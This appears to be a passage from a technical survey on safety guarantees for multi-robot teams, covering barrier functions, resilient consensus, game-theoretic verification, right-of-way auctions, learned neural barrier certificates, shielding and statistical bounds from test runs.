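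Another approach, *bounded synthesis*, limits the size of the controllers. As *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes, it looks for controllers with a fixed number of internal states and raises that number if it finds none. This works for any arrangement, with or without forks. The search eventually finds finite controllers if they exist, but otherwise it can go on forever.

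Limiting each agent's memory also makes Dec-POMDPs easier to solve. Suppose an agent has two possible observations, two actions and four memory states. For each of the eight combinations of memory and observation, its policy chooses one of two actions and one of four next memory states. That gives 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible policies, however long the mission lasts. The 2026 paper on risk-seeking policy iteration uses such compressed memories and proves that its search converges. The resulting policy may not be the best possible, since the best one may need more memory. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) simplifies the problem differently, by considering only actions whose outcomes are certain. One of its examples is a team of robots finding their way through a forest.

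### Planning over beliefs

A planner can account for a robot's uncertainty in the plan itself. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs describe this for a single robot whose sensors are accurate in some areas and poor in others. Their specification requires the robot to stay in one region until its position estimate is accurate enough, and to drive slowly whenever the estimate is poor. The planner can then send the robot through areas with good sensing before it has to pass close to an obstacle.

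Robots in a team may hold different beliefs and so choose actions that don't fit together. In *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs* (Shimron and Indelman, 2025), each of two agents considers everything the other might have observed but not shared. For each possibility, it calculates which joint action would be best if both knew everything. If one action is best with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent selects it, and otherwise it communicates. It then repeats the reasoning from the other agent's point of view, to find the probability that the other will select the same action.

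In the smallest test, two agents search four cells for fire with sensors that are correct 75 percent of the time. Each agent has looked once at the cell to the right and seen no fire. Based on its own observation alone, each would look at that cell again. But the two observations together make the cell below more uncertain than the cell to the right, so both agents should go down. With ε = 0.3, both chose to go down without sharing their observations.

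Shimron and Indelman scored the results by the uncertainty that remained once all the data were combined, with zero as the best possible score. Their method averaged −1.31 over 25 runs, the same as a planner with full sharing. Two methods that relied on each agent's own information averaged −1.37, a difference smaller than the reported spread of the results. The computation also grows quickly, because an agent has to consider every combination of unshared observations, about a million if each agent has made ten yes-or-no observations.

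A probability of agreement may be enough for a search but not for avoiding collisions. Suppose two robots meet at the passage, and one load in ten is urgent. A robot with an urgent load can be 90 percent sure that the other will wait. If each robot goes ahead whenever its load is urgent, they collide in one of every 100 encounters.

### Delay and position error as extra distance

Collision avoidance in open space doesn't require the robots to know the same things. Each robot can allow for what it doesn't know by keeping a greater distance. If A has a position report from B that is τ seconds old, the true distance between them is at least

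d − v_B τ − e_A − e_B

where d is the distance A calculates, v_B is B's top speed, and e_A and e_B are the largest errors in the two positions.

At full speed, the corridor robots have to start braking when they are 5 meters apart. Suppose each position can be off by 10 centimeters and B's report can be half a second old. B may have come 1 meter closer since it sent the report, so A has to start braking when it calculates a distance of 6.2 meters. If the report can be two seconds old, that distance rises to 9.2 meters.

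A can stay closer to B if B also reports its speed. If B reported half a second ago that it was standing still, and it can accelerate at no more than 1 meter per second squared, it has moved at most 12.5 centimeters since then. All the positions B could have reached form its *reachable set*, which grows until the next report arrives.

*Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Book and Bradley, 2026) combines reachable sets with a safety filter. Each agent calculates where its neighbors could be and chooses a command that avoids collisions. It also sends its own state early when it judges that its neighbors' uncertainty is becoming risky. In simulated chases, agents sent 77.5 percent fewer messages than when they communicated periodically or after set events, and there were no collisions. The proof requires a limit on how old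 a report can get. After a minute of silence, a robot with a top speed of 2 meters per second could be anywhere within 120 meters of its last reported position, so its neighbors have to rely on their own sensors.

Robots that rely only on their own sensors must keep one another in view. *Robust Trajectory Generation and Control for Quadrotor Motion Planning* (2025) makes this a barrier condition, so that a drone with a limited field of view keeps its neighbors visible as it moves. The method needs no communication and tolerates brief losses of tracking. Its tests included ten simulated robots and two physical drones.

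### Safety with a chosen probability

Safety margins sized for the largest possible error can be wasteful, because such errors may be rare. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2019) instead presents a filter that requires each pair of robots to satisfy the barrier condition with at least a probability σ chosen by the designer, given the noise in their measurements and motion. The noise must have known limits. The method uses the noise distribution to calculate a linear constraint on the robots' commands, so the filter is still a quadratic program. The robots can split this constraint using shares fixed in advance, so they don't need to exchange messages.

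In one simulation, six robots swapped places with noisy position measurements and disturbed motion. Two collided when using an ordinary barrier filter that treated the measurements as exact. The new filter, with σ = 0.9, prevented collisions. It also prevented collisions among 11 simulated drones with position errors of up to 20 centimeters in each direction, and took less than 2 milliseconds per drone to compute.

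However, σ applies to a single time step. If errors are independent from one step to the next, the guaranteed probability that a pair stays safe for *n* steps is only σⁿ. The table shows this for two robots on a line, each with a position error equally likely to take any value up to 20 centimeters in either direction.

| Confidence per step | Extra distance | Guaranteed probability of no collision in 1,000 steps |
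|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 cm | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 34 cm | 0.00004 |
| 0.99999 | 39.8 cm | 0.99 |
| 1 | 40 cm | 1 |

These are lower bounds, and actual collisions may be much rarer. Luo and colleagues kept the confidence level per step because a level for the whole run could make the robots too cautious. Position errors often persist from one step to the next, so the independence assumption is doubtful, but the third row barely depends on it. With a failure probability of at most 0.00001 per step, the probability of any failure over 1,000 steps can't exceed 0.01, whether or not the errors are independent. In this example, a 99 percent guarantee for the whole run saves only 2 millimeters compared with allowing for the worst case.

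## Guarantees among agents that want different things

A safety margin can allow for uncertainty about a neighbor's position, but most of the filters described so far also rely on the neighbor to help avoid a collision. When robots A and B are 3 meters apart in the corridor, the barrier condition limits their closing speed to 1.33 meters per second, or 0.67 each. Suppose B belongs to another company and drives at 1 meter per second. Even if A keeps to its half, the robots close at 1.67 meters per second, which violates the shared condition. If A continues to follow its half of the limit and B doesn't slow down, they are 1 meter apart after about 1.5 seconds, and B is still approaching at 1 meter per second.

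A could instead take full responsibility for avoiding a collision by subtracting B's speed from the limit. When the robots are 3 meters apart, A may advance at no more than 0.33 meters per second. At 2.41 meters it must stop, and at 1 meter it must back away at 1 meter per second. After five seconds, A is about 3 meters behind its starting point and still reversing. This keeps the robots at least 1 meter apart, but only if A can reverse as fast as B advances and has room behind it.

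What A can guarantee therefore depends on what it assumes about B, whose top speed is 2 meters per second.

| Assumption about B | What A may do at 3 meters | What breaks the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| B cooperates | Advance at up to 0.67 m/s | B takes less than its half of the burden |
| B pursues its own goal | Depends on what B gains by yielding | B has a different goal, or doesn't act on it as predicted |
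| B does its worst | Reverse at 0.67 m/s or more | A runs out of speed or room |

Robots from two companies in one building, or language-model agents that serve different users, mostly fit the middle row. However, the worst case is easier to analyze because A needs no information about B's goals.

### The worst case as a game

In a *differential game*, two players continuously steer the same system toward opposite goals. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) uses such a game to calculate which states are unsafe. A pursuer tries to drive the system into a target set, such as the states in which two aircraft are within five miles of each other, and an evader tries to keep it out. The *backward reachable set* contains every state from which the pursuer can force the system into the target within a given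 time, whatever the evader does. For an aircraft, this set extends many miles ahead but not far behind, because aircraft always fly forward.

The answer depends on what the players know about each other. Mitchell and colleagues let the pursuer respond to the evader's current command, but not to future ones. This gives the pursuer a slight advantage, which can only enlarge the set, so any error is on the safe side. The pursuer's command can also represent wind or an uncertain property of the aircraft. This may be too pessimistic for a property such as an unknown weight, since the calculation lets the weight jump between values at the worst moments.

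To find the set, they compute a function φ that is zero or negative exactly inside it. At time zero, φ is zero or negative exactly in the target set. They then solve the following equation backward in time:

∂φ/∂t + min{0, maxₐ min_b ∇φ · f(x, a, b)} = 0

Here f describes how the state changes, a is the evader's command, chosen to raise φ, and b is the pursuer's, chosen to lower it. The zero keeps a state in the set once the pursuer can force it into the target, even if the evader could then leave the target.

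In the corridor, the state is just the distance d, and φ starts as d − 1. Suppose A can reverse at 1.5 meters per second and B can advance at 2. If both move at full speed, the gap shrinks by half a meter per second, so for a time limit of T seconds, φ = d − 1 − 0.5T. Within 10 seconds, B can force the gap down to 1 meter from any distance up to 6 meters. If A could also reverse at 2 meters per second, the set would never grow beyond the target. But if there is a wall behind A, the calculation has to include A's position as a second dimension, and with enough time B can pin A against the wall from any distance, unless A reaches the bay first.

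The computer solves the equation on a grid of states, so each added dimension multiplies the computation required. With 100 grid points per dimension, three dimensions need a million points and six need a trillion. In 2005, systems with up to three dimensions were quick to analyze, and those with four or five were slow but feasible. Two aircraft at the same altitude need three dimensions, for their relative position and heading, and a third aircraft adds three more. The method therefore suits pairs better than larger teams.

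### Barrier functions against hostile robots

Usevitch and Panagou (2021), in *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, avoid the grid by putting the worst case into the barrier condition. The rate of change of h is a sum with one contribution from each robot. For each hostile robot, the filter uses the most damaging contribution that the robot's motors allow, which it finds by solving a small linear program. The normal robots then have to choose commands for which

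(normal robots' contributions) + (hostile robots' worst contributions) ≥ −α(h) + η

where η is a margin for disturbances and for the time between updates. Each normal robot can solve its own version of this problem, using the latest commands that the other normal robots have broadcast. Their clocks don't have to agree.

The guarantee covers anything the hostile robots do within their limits, because the filter is designed for the most damaging command those limits allow. Designing for the worst case also makes the normal robots very cautious. In the simple corridor model, A would have to reverse whenever B was less than 4.24 meters away, even if B was standing still, because B might start moving at top speed at any moment.

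The method assumes that the normal robots know which robots are hostile. It also needs a command that satisfies the condition at every update, and Usevitch and Panagou leave open when such a command exists. Sometimes none does, for example when hostile robots surround a normal one or pin it against an obstacle. The robot then applies the command that does the most to raise h. Usevitch and Panagou prove that this keeps the team in the safe set if, throughout a band just inside the set's edge, the normal robots can raise h more than the hostile robots can lower it.

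Usevitch and Panagou tested the method in two simulations. In one, two of five wheeled robots chased the nearest normal robot. In the other, four hostile agents chased four normal ones in three dimensions. The normal robots stayed safe in both, but the pursuers' top speed was only half that of the normal robots in the first and three-quarters in the second. When the first simulation was repeated without the margin η, the normal robots temporarily violated the safety condition. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) extends guarantees of this kind to barrier functions whose values are matrices instead of single numbers.

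### Agreement when some robots are faulty

Robots often have to agree on a number, such as the position of a meeting point along an aisle, without knowing which of them are faulty. In the usual method, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbors'. If a single robot never changes its value, all the others can converge to that value.

*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analyzes a simple defense against faulty robots. The designer chooses a number F of faulty robots to tolerate. Each robot discards the F highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest values below its own, then averages the rest.

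Suppose four normal robots propose meeting at 10, 11, 12 and 13 meters, and a faulty one keeps proposing 100. Plain averaging would move every normal robot to 29.2 meters in the first round. With F = 1, the robot at 12 discards 100 and 10 and stays at 12. The robot at 10 receives no lower value, so it discards only 100 and moves to 11.5. After one round, the normal robots are at 11.5, 12, 12 and 12.

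As long as no robot has more than F faulty neighbors, the normal robots' values stay within the range in which they started, whatever the network looks like. Any faulty value that is not discarded must lie within that range. Faulty robots can still influence where in the range the team ends up.

Whether the normal robots reach agreement depends on the network. In *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012) give an example in which agreement fails even though the network is highly connected. Suppose two rooms each contain ten robots that can all hear each other, and each robot also hears exactly one robot in the other room. This network would stay connected if any nine robots failed. But if one room starts at 10 meters and the other at 20, every robot discards the only value it hears from the other room, so the two rooms never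 agree, even though no robot is faulty.

A network is *r-robust* if, for any two non-overlapping groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbors outside its group. If every normal robot has at most F faulty neighbors, (2F + 1)-robustness is enough for the normal robots to approach a common value. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022), the normal robots in some 2F-robust networks fail to do so.

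LeBlanc and colleagues found an exact condition for a fixed network with at most F faulty robots in total, each of which sends the same value to all its neighbors. For every two non-overlapping groups of robots, those with at least F + 1 neighbors outside their own group must number at least F + 1 or include every robot in one of the groups. If some pair of groups fails this test, the faulty robots could be exactly the ones with that many outside neighbors. They could hold their values fixed, and the normal robots in each group would discard everything they heard from outside it. If every robot can hear every other, the condition means that fewer than half of them are faulty.

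Zhang and colleagues prove that checking a network's robustness is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more, so computing time can rise steeply with the number of robots. They also show that in large random networks, robustness appears at the same density of links as ordinary connectivity. But walls and shelves don't block links at random, so the two-room problem is realistic for robots. For moving teams, *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) gives a condition that takes less computation to check, based on the smallest number of neighbors any normal robot has.

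### What a coalition can enforce

In most teams, some agents cooperate and others can't be relied on. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in 1997, describes what a group of agents can achieve in this situation. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F φ means that group A has a strategy that eventually makes φ true, whatever the other agents do.

Suppose robots A and B are on opposite sides of a doorway. At each step, a robot beside the door can wait or enter, and a robot in the doorway can stay there or drive through. If both are in the doorway at once, they crash and neither gets through.

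| Formula | True? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬crash | Yes | A can wait beside the door forever |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F through_A | No | B can stay in the doorway |
| ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F both_through | Yes | They can take turns |

To check an "eventually" formula, software first marks the states where the goal holds. It then marks every state from which the coalition has a move that leads to a marked state whatever the others do, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The result is the finite counterpart of a backward reachable set, except that the coalition is trying to reach the target. When all the agents see the whole state, checking time grows only in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula.

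If agents see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can check every ATL formula. For a coalition of two robots with different observations, such an algorithm would have to solve the distributed synthesis problem from the previous section, which is undecidable. Checking ATL formulas becomes decidable if the agents' memory is limited.

### Properties that hold in equilibrium

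ATL treats every agent outside the coalition as an opponent, so A can't guarantee that it will get through the doorway, even though B has nothing to gain by staying there. *Rational verification* gives each agent its own goal and checks whether a property holds in some equilibrium of the resulting game, or in every one.

Suppose each robot's only goal is to get through the doorway eventually. In one equilibrium A goes first and B follows, and in another B goes first. The property "A goes first" therefore holds in some equilibria but not all.

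"The robots never crash" doesn't hold in every equilibrium. Suppose each robot's strategy is to enter at once and stay in the doorway, so they crash. If A alone had waited instead, B would have blocked the doorway forever, and A still wouldn't have gotten through. The same is true for B, so neither robot can do better by changing its strategy alone, and the crash is an equilibrium. Changing each robot's goal to "get through without crashing" wouldn't remove this equilibrium, because a robot that waited would still fail to get through. To remove it, an engineer would have to make each robot prefer waiting forever to crashing.

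When the goals are LTL formulas, checking whether a property holds in some equilibrium, or in every one, can take doubly exponential time. Chance complicates the analysis further. PRISM-games extends PRISM, the model checker that Konur and colleagues used for foraging swarms, to games in which moves have random outcomes. It can look for an equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

A simplified doorway example illustrates the calculation. Suppose a robot that enters alone gets through with probability 0.9 and otherwise rolls back to its own side. Each robot's payoff is its probability of getting through before a deadline. If the deadline allows two steps, the highest possible total payoff is 1.80. In one equilibrium that achieves this total, A goes first and tries again if it fails, so its payoff is 0.99. B goes second only if A succeeds, so its payoff is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

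With only one step, the best total is 0.9, reached when one robot enters and the other waits. Both robots entering and crashing, for a total of zero, is also an equilibrium, because a robot that waited instead would still miss the deadline. An engineer who looked only at the best total would not see this.

### Why an equilibrium guarantees less than a safety proof

A worst-case safety proof for A covers everything B can physically do, but an equilibrium result applies only if every agent plays its part in the same equilibrium, and nothing forces them to. B's owner may have given it a different goal, or its controller may not have found the equilibrium strategy. The definition of equilibrium also rules out only gains from one agent deviating alone, so two agents may still gain by deviating together.

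When there are several equilibria, rational agents can still crash. If robots A and B both expect to go through a doorway first, each plays its part in a different equilibrium, and they collide. If each robot picks one of the two orders at random, they crash in a quarter of encounters and both wait in another quarter.

Even a single equilibrium with sensible payoffs may include crashes. Suppose a robot saves 5 seconds by entering while the other waits, and a crash delays each robot by 20 minutes. In one equilibrium, each robot enters with probability 1/241, which makes entering and waiting equally good on average. They crash in one of every 58,081 encounters, or about once every two months at 1,000 encounters a day. A higher penalty makes crashes rarer in this equilibrium, but no finite penalty rules them out. A designer who needs a safety guarantee therefore has to impose safety as a constraint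 and let the agents choose by preference only among safe actions.

### Bidding for the right of way

Some constraints also determine who gives way. The yielding matrix does this for crossings, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety makes the rear car responsible for the gap. Such rules don't account for the urgency of each robot's job. The robots' owners know how urgent the jobs are, but they have a reason to exaggerate if asked.

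Corbin, Li and Rogers (2026), in *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences*, combine a barrier function with an auction. If the robots' nominal commands violate the barrier condition, the shortfall S is the correction that they have to make together. They bid for shares of an *avoidance credit*, and the shares add up to 1. A robot with share cᵢ must contribute

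(1 − cᵢ)S / Σⱼ(1 − cⱼ)

If A and B are the only robots involved and A wins 70 percent of the credit, A makes 30 percent of the correction and B makes the rest. The contributions always add up to S, so the barrier condition holds however the auction divides the credit.

The payment rule discourages exaggerated bids. In the simplest case, A and B bid for a single right of way, which is worth 8 to A and 5 to B. The higher bidder gets it and pays the other's bid. If both bid honestly, A wins and pays 5. A would still pay 5 if it won with a lower bid, and it would lose the right of way if it bid below 5. If B bid 9, it would win but pay 8 for something worth 5 to it.

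In Corbin and colleagues' auction, each robot bids a price and a quantity, and pays for the loss its presence causes the others. They cite earlier auction theory, which found that honest bidding is *weakly dominant*, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the other robots bid. The robots reveal their bids but not their full preferences.

An experiment tested this with four physical robots that drove at a constant speed and could avoid one another only by steering. Robot 1 met each of the others in turn. All four started with the same preferences, but each encounter multiplied the value a robot placed on credit by eight. Robot 1 therefore won 50 percent of the credit in its first encounter, 71 percent in the second and 92 percent in the third. The table compares the total corrective turning, in radians, with the total under an ordinary safety filter.

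| Robot | Ordinary filter | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.20 | 3.40 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| Total | 10.70 | 10.66 |

The robots kept the required distance under both methods. The auction spread the turning more evenly, although robot 4 turned the most after a single encounter. Corbin and colleagues leave guarantees of long-term fairness for later work.

A robot that bids honestly can still gain by misreporting its nominal command, because the method takes nominal commands as given. Suppose A and B each have half the credit and the shortfall is 1 unit, so each must correct by 0.5. If A reports a nominal command that is 1 unit more dangerous than the one it intends, the shortfall becomes 2 and each robot's share becomes 1. A's correction cancels its exaggeration, so A drives as it intended while B makes the whole correction.

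The robots also bid before they know how much total correction an encounter will require, because the shortfall changes as they move. The safety proof assumes that every robot then carries out its assigned correction, but Corbin and colleagues have not yet shown that the robots' motors can always do so.

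## Learned controllers and guarantees that rest on samples

Every barrier function so far was a formula that someone worked out by hand, such as the squared distance between two robots minus the squared safety distance. This is manageable when the robots move in simple ways. It is harder for a small quadrotor, whose state has 12 numbers (for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate) and whose four motors have limited thrust. Garg and colleagues note that no general method finds a barrier function for every multi-robot system. One automatic method works for polynomial equations of motion, but its computing time grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomials. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to serve as barrier functions, usually together with a controller.

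### Training on sampled states

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, trained two networks at once. One computes a barrier value h from a robot's own state and the states of the neighbors it observes. The other uses the same information to choose the robot's command. The function h has to meet three conditions:

- It is at least zero in every starting state.
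- It is negative in every state where the robot is too close to another.
- Wherever h is at least zero, it satisfies the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

If these conditions hold for every robot, the team stays safe without a central computer. But h also changes when the neighbors move, so each robot's safety depends on the others' controllers meeting the conditions too.

Training turns each condition into a penalty. For the barrier condition, the penalty is max(0, m − dh/dt − α(h)), where the margin m is 0.01. Suppose α(h) = h and, in one sampled state, h is 0.5 and falling by 0.7 per second. The condition allows h to fall by at most 0.5 per second, so the penalty is 0.01 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.21. An optimizer adjusts both networks to reduce the penalties over many samples. Another penalty, with a smaller weight, keeps the commands close to those of a controller that steers toward the goal.

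Because the networks accept any number of neighbors in any order, Qin and colleagues could train them on eight drones and copy them to 1,024 drones in a simulated maze. If a command violated the barrier condition during a test, another procedure adjusted it until the condition held or the procedure reached its limit on attempts. With 1,024 drones, the procedure adjusted commands in about 17 percent of time steps.

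The drones kept a safe distance 99.56 percent of the time, or 97.41 percent without the adjustments. Even at the higher rate, an average of four or five of the 1,024 drones were too close to something at any moment. Qin and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to states outside the training samples, where the conditions may not hold.

### One barrier function for any team size

*Graph* barrier functions represent robots as nodes and link those within sensing range. A neural network then combines information from each robot's neighbors using learned weights. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) introduced the first version and included a safety theorem for a team of a given size.

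*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to teams of any size. A neighbor that enters or leaves sensing range could make h jump, which would break the usual proof. The paper therefore requires each neighbor's influence on h to fade smoothly to zero at the edge of that range. The proof also uses the fact that only a limited number of robots fit within range at safe distances. A single function of a robot's neighborhood can then certify a team of eight or a thousand robots, provided the function meets the barrier condition in every possible neighborhood.

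Zhang and colleagues also changed the training. To exclude states in which a robot was moving too fast to stop, in most tests they counted a state as safe only if the current controller kept the robot out of collisions for the next 32 time steps. Earlier training had pulled the controller toward goal-seeking commands that ignored safety, which conflicted with the barrier penalties. They instead pulled it toward the output of a central safety filter, which the robots don't need after training.

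Later work gives the networks more information about the problem. Shifting a whole scene sideways or turning it around a vertical axis doesn't change how safe it is, though tilting it can, because of gravity. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas, 2025) builds this symmetry into the networks, so what they learn from one encounter also applies to shifted and turned copies of it.

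*Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to teams of different robots. Its networks receive a description of how much each robot can change its velocity in each direction within a short time. A new type of robot can therefore join without retraining, but with less safety. The average safety rate was 97.7 percent for types included in training and 86.1 percent when car-like robots appeared only in the tests.

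The table gives results from simulations. For Qin and colleagues, the safety rate is the share of time that robots spent at a safe distance. For the others, it is the share of robots that got through a whole run without coming too close to anything, and the success rate is the share that also reached their goals.

| Work | Training | Test | Safety rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 8 drones | 1,024 drones | 99.56% | Not given |
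| Zhang and colleagues | 8 agents, 8 obstacles | 1,024 agents, 128 obstacles | Over 98% | Over 98% |
| Bousias and colleagues | 8 drones, 5 obstacles | 64 drones | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Bousias and colleagues | 8 drones, 5 obstacles | 512 drones | About 90% | Lower than at 64 |
| Kim and colleagues | 8 robots of 4 types | 128 robots of 4 types | 98.9% | 95.2% |

Crowding seems to matter more than the number of robots. In the test by Zhang and colleagues shown in the table, the agents had simple linear dynamics and were at most twice as densely packed as in training. In other tests, 1,024 agents were 8 to 32 times as densely packed as in training, and some had more complicated dynamics. For teams of this size in general, Zhang and colleagues report only that the safety rate is over 80 percent.

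Bousias and colleagues tested 64 drones at the same density as in training and 512 drones at eight times that density. In the denser test, the older GCBF+ method kept only 77.8 percent of the drones safe and averaged more than 1.5 collisions per drone, compared with about 0.5 for the symmetric networks. Dense crowds are harder for any controller, but they also produce neighborhoods unlike those in the training samples.

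Crowding also causes deadlocks. Zhang and colleagues found that fewer agents reached their goals as density rose, probably because the goal-seeking controller behind GCBF+ can't resolve deadlocks. Eappen and colleagues used GCBF+ as the learned controller to carry out their temporal logic plans.

### The gap between the theorem and the tests

The theorem guarantees that the team is safe if the learned function satisfies the barrier condition everywhere. Training and testing show only that it does so on all or nearly all of the sampled states, so the theorem doesn't establish that any of these trained teams is safe. This is why learned certificates passed only on theory in Garg and colleagues' grading.

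Checking the barrier condition at sampled states can sometimes prove that it holds at the states between them. Suppose the condition holds with a margin of 0.02 at every sample, and its left side never changes by more than the largest change in any coordinate of the state. The condition then holds at every state within 0.02 of a sample in each coordinate, so samples can be 0.04 apart. For a robot with one neighbor in the plane, four numbers describe their relative position and velocity. If each ranges over one unit, 25⁴ (about 390,000) samples are enough. With five neighbors there are 20 numbers, and the same coverage takes about 9 × 10²⁷ samples.

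Verifying the networks exactly avoids sampling, but Garg and colleagues report that this is generally intractable for networks with more than a few hundred neurons. Each GCBF+ network has about 1,800 hidden units. Zhang and colleagues call it "difficult, if not impossible" to verify that their method always keeps the system safe.

Kim and colleagues' proof rests on explicit assumptions that any barrier proof needs, including that the commands satisfy the barrier condition at all times. The learned controller updates its commands only at intervals, and Kim and colleagues leave a guarantee for it to future work.

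Qin and colleagues offer a weaker, statistical result, a bound on the probability that a new run violates the conditions. The bound tightens as the number of training runs grows, but it contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give a failure rate for any particular team. The bound also assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the training runs, which is hard to ensure because every change to the controller changes where the robots go. Qin and colleagues therefore collected new samples after each update, and argue that the mismatch becomes negligible once training settles down.

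### Shields

A *shield* blocks unsafe actions both while a controller is learning and afterward, so nobody has to verify the controller itself. The safety filters in earlier sections are shields for continuous commands. For robots that choose among a finite number of actions, software can build a shield by solving a game like those in the previous section. The software finds the states from which the team can stay safe forever, and the shield allows only joint actions that lead to those states.

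*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes a shield that changes the robots' joint action only when it is unsafe, and then changes the actions of as few robots as possible. For example, suppose two robots are on neighboring squares. If the left robot stays and the right one moves left, they collide, so the shield makes both stay and gives the right robot a penalty to learn from. The shield needs only a coarse model (here, of the distance between the robots), and the robots learn everything else by trial and error.

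The computation needed to build such a shield grows exponentially with the number of robots. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also divided the map into regions, each with its own shield that robots join and leave at the borders. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes a later version in which the shields of nearby robots merge as needed. These shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they don't guarantee lasting safety. For example, a shield that looks one second ahead could allow a speed from which a robot needs two seconds to stop.

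Giving each robot its own shield removes the central computer but can forbid safe behavior. Suppose robots A and B stand on opposite sides of a doorway. A central shield only has to prevent them from entering together, so it lets either one enter alone or both wait. If separate shields can't communicate, every combination of actions they allow must be safe. So if A's shield lets A enter, B's shield has to make B wait, even when A waits too.

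This loss doesn't always hurt the team. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tested shields for agents that see only part of the situation and found that the shields could improve safety while maintaining or even improving task performance. But *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that a shield can become so restrictive that the agent can't explore enough to find the best policy.

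Zhang and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' barrier filter, which makes a robot brake as hard as it can when the filter's optimization problem has no solution. The filter kept almost 100 percent of the agents safe, more than the same filter without the braking rule, but it was so cautious that few of them reached their goals. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the remaining safety violations occurred because the simulation updated commands at intervals, while the filter's proof assumes continuous updates.

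*Model predictive shielding* is designed to interfere less. It accepts a learned action only if a backup controller could still bring the system to a state where it can stay safe. In a version for teams, only the robots that need the backup controller switch to it. Garg and colleagues point out that this version needs a central computer, which may limit the size of the team.

### Limits on average cost

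Reinforcement learning can also train robots to behave safely. The simplest way is to penalize collisions in the reward, but the robots may then accept some collisions to reach their goals faster. Garg and colleagues cite one such method with violations in more than 3 percent of cases for eight agents, and another that reached this level with 20 agents. A large enough penalty makes safe behavior optimal in theory, but it also makes rewards vary more, which can make training less effective.

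*Constrained* reinforcement learning sets a separate limit on cost. The usual constraint is

E[Σₖ βᵏC(xₖ)] ≤ d

where C(xₖ) is the cost of the state at step k, β is a discount factor between 0 and 1, d is the limit, and E denotes the average over runs. Suppose each step in a collision costs 1, discounting is negligible, and d is 0.1. The constraint then allows a one-step collision in every tenth run, or a ten-step collision in every hundredth. It limits the average, so it doesn't guarantee that any given run is safe.

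Setting the limit to zero would rule out collisions, but practical algorithms aren't guaranteed to meet it. One method for teams has a proof that every update improves the reward and keeps the policy within the limit. Garg and colleagues note that the proof assumes a safe initial policy, exact knowledge of future rewards and costs, and an exact solution to an optimization problem at each step. The working version approximates the last two. Methods that train each agent separately may approach a safe policy over time but provide no guarantee before they converge.

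### Margins from recorded runs

Conformal prediction can attach an error rate to predictions of motion as well as to translated instructions. Suppose a program predicts where ten robots will be over the next ten seconds. An engineer records 99 runs and notes for each the largest distance between any robot's predicted and actual positions at any time. For a 5 percent error rate, the ranking rule used for translations sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these 99 values. If that value is 40 centimeters, there is at least a 95 percent chance that all ten robots will stay within 40 centimeters of their predicted positions throughout a new run. A planner can use this guarantee for the whole run by adding 40 centimeters to its safety distance.

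Taking the largest error in each run greatly reduces the data needed. Ten robots over 100 time steps involve 1,000 separate predictions. To get the same guarantee by bounding each error separately, the engineer would have to hold each bound to an error rate of 0.00005, which requires at least 19,999 recorded runs.

The method doesn't need a model of the prediction errors, but it assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones. The planner can undermine this assumption, because once it uses the wider margin, its robot takes different paths, the other robots react, and the prediction errors may grow. The 95 percent is also an average over all the sets of recordings the engineer might have made. For any one set of 99 recordings, the true figure could easily be 93 or 97 percent.

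### What a number of safe runs shows

Suppose a team completes 1,000 independent test runs without a collision. If each run has probability p of a collision, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.003. An engineer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the collision rate is at most 0.3 percent. A fleet that makes 1,000 such runs a day could still have three collisions a day. Reducing the bound to one in a million takes about three million runs without a collision.

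Published tests are usually much smaller. Kim and colleagues report a safety rate of 100 percent for 16 robots in 32 random scenarios. By the same calculation, this is consistent with a violation in up to 9 percent of runs.

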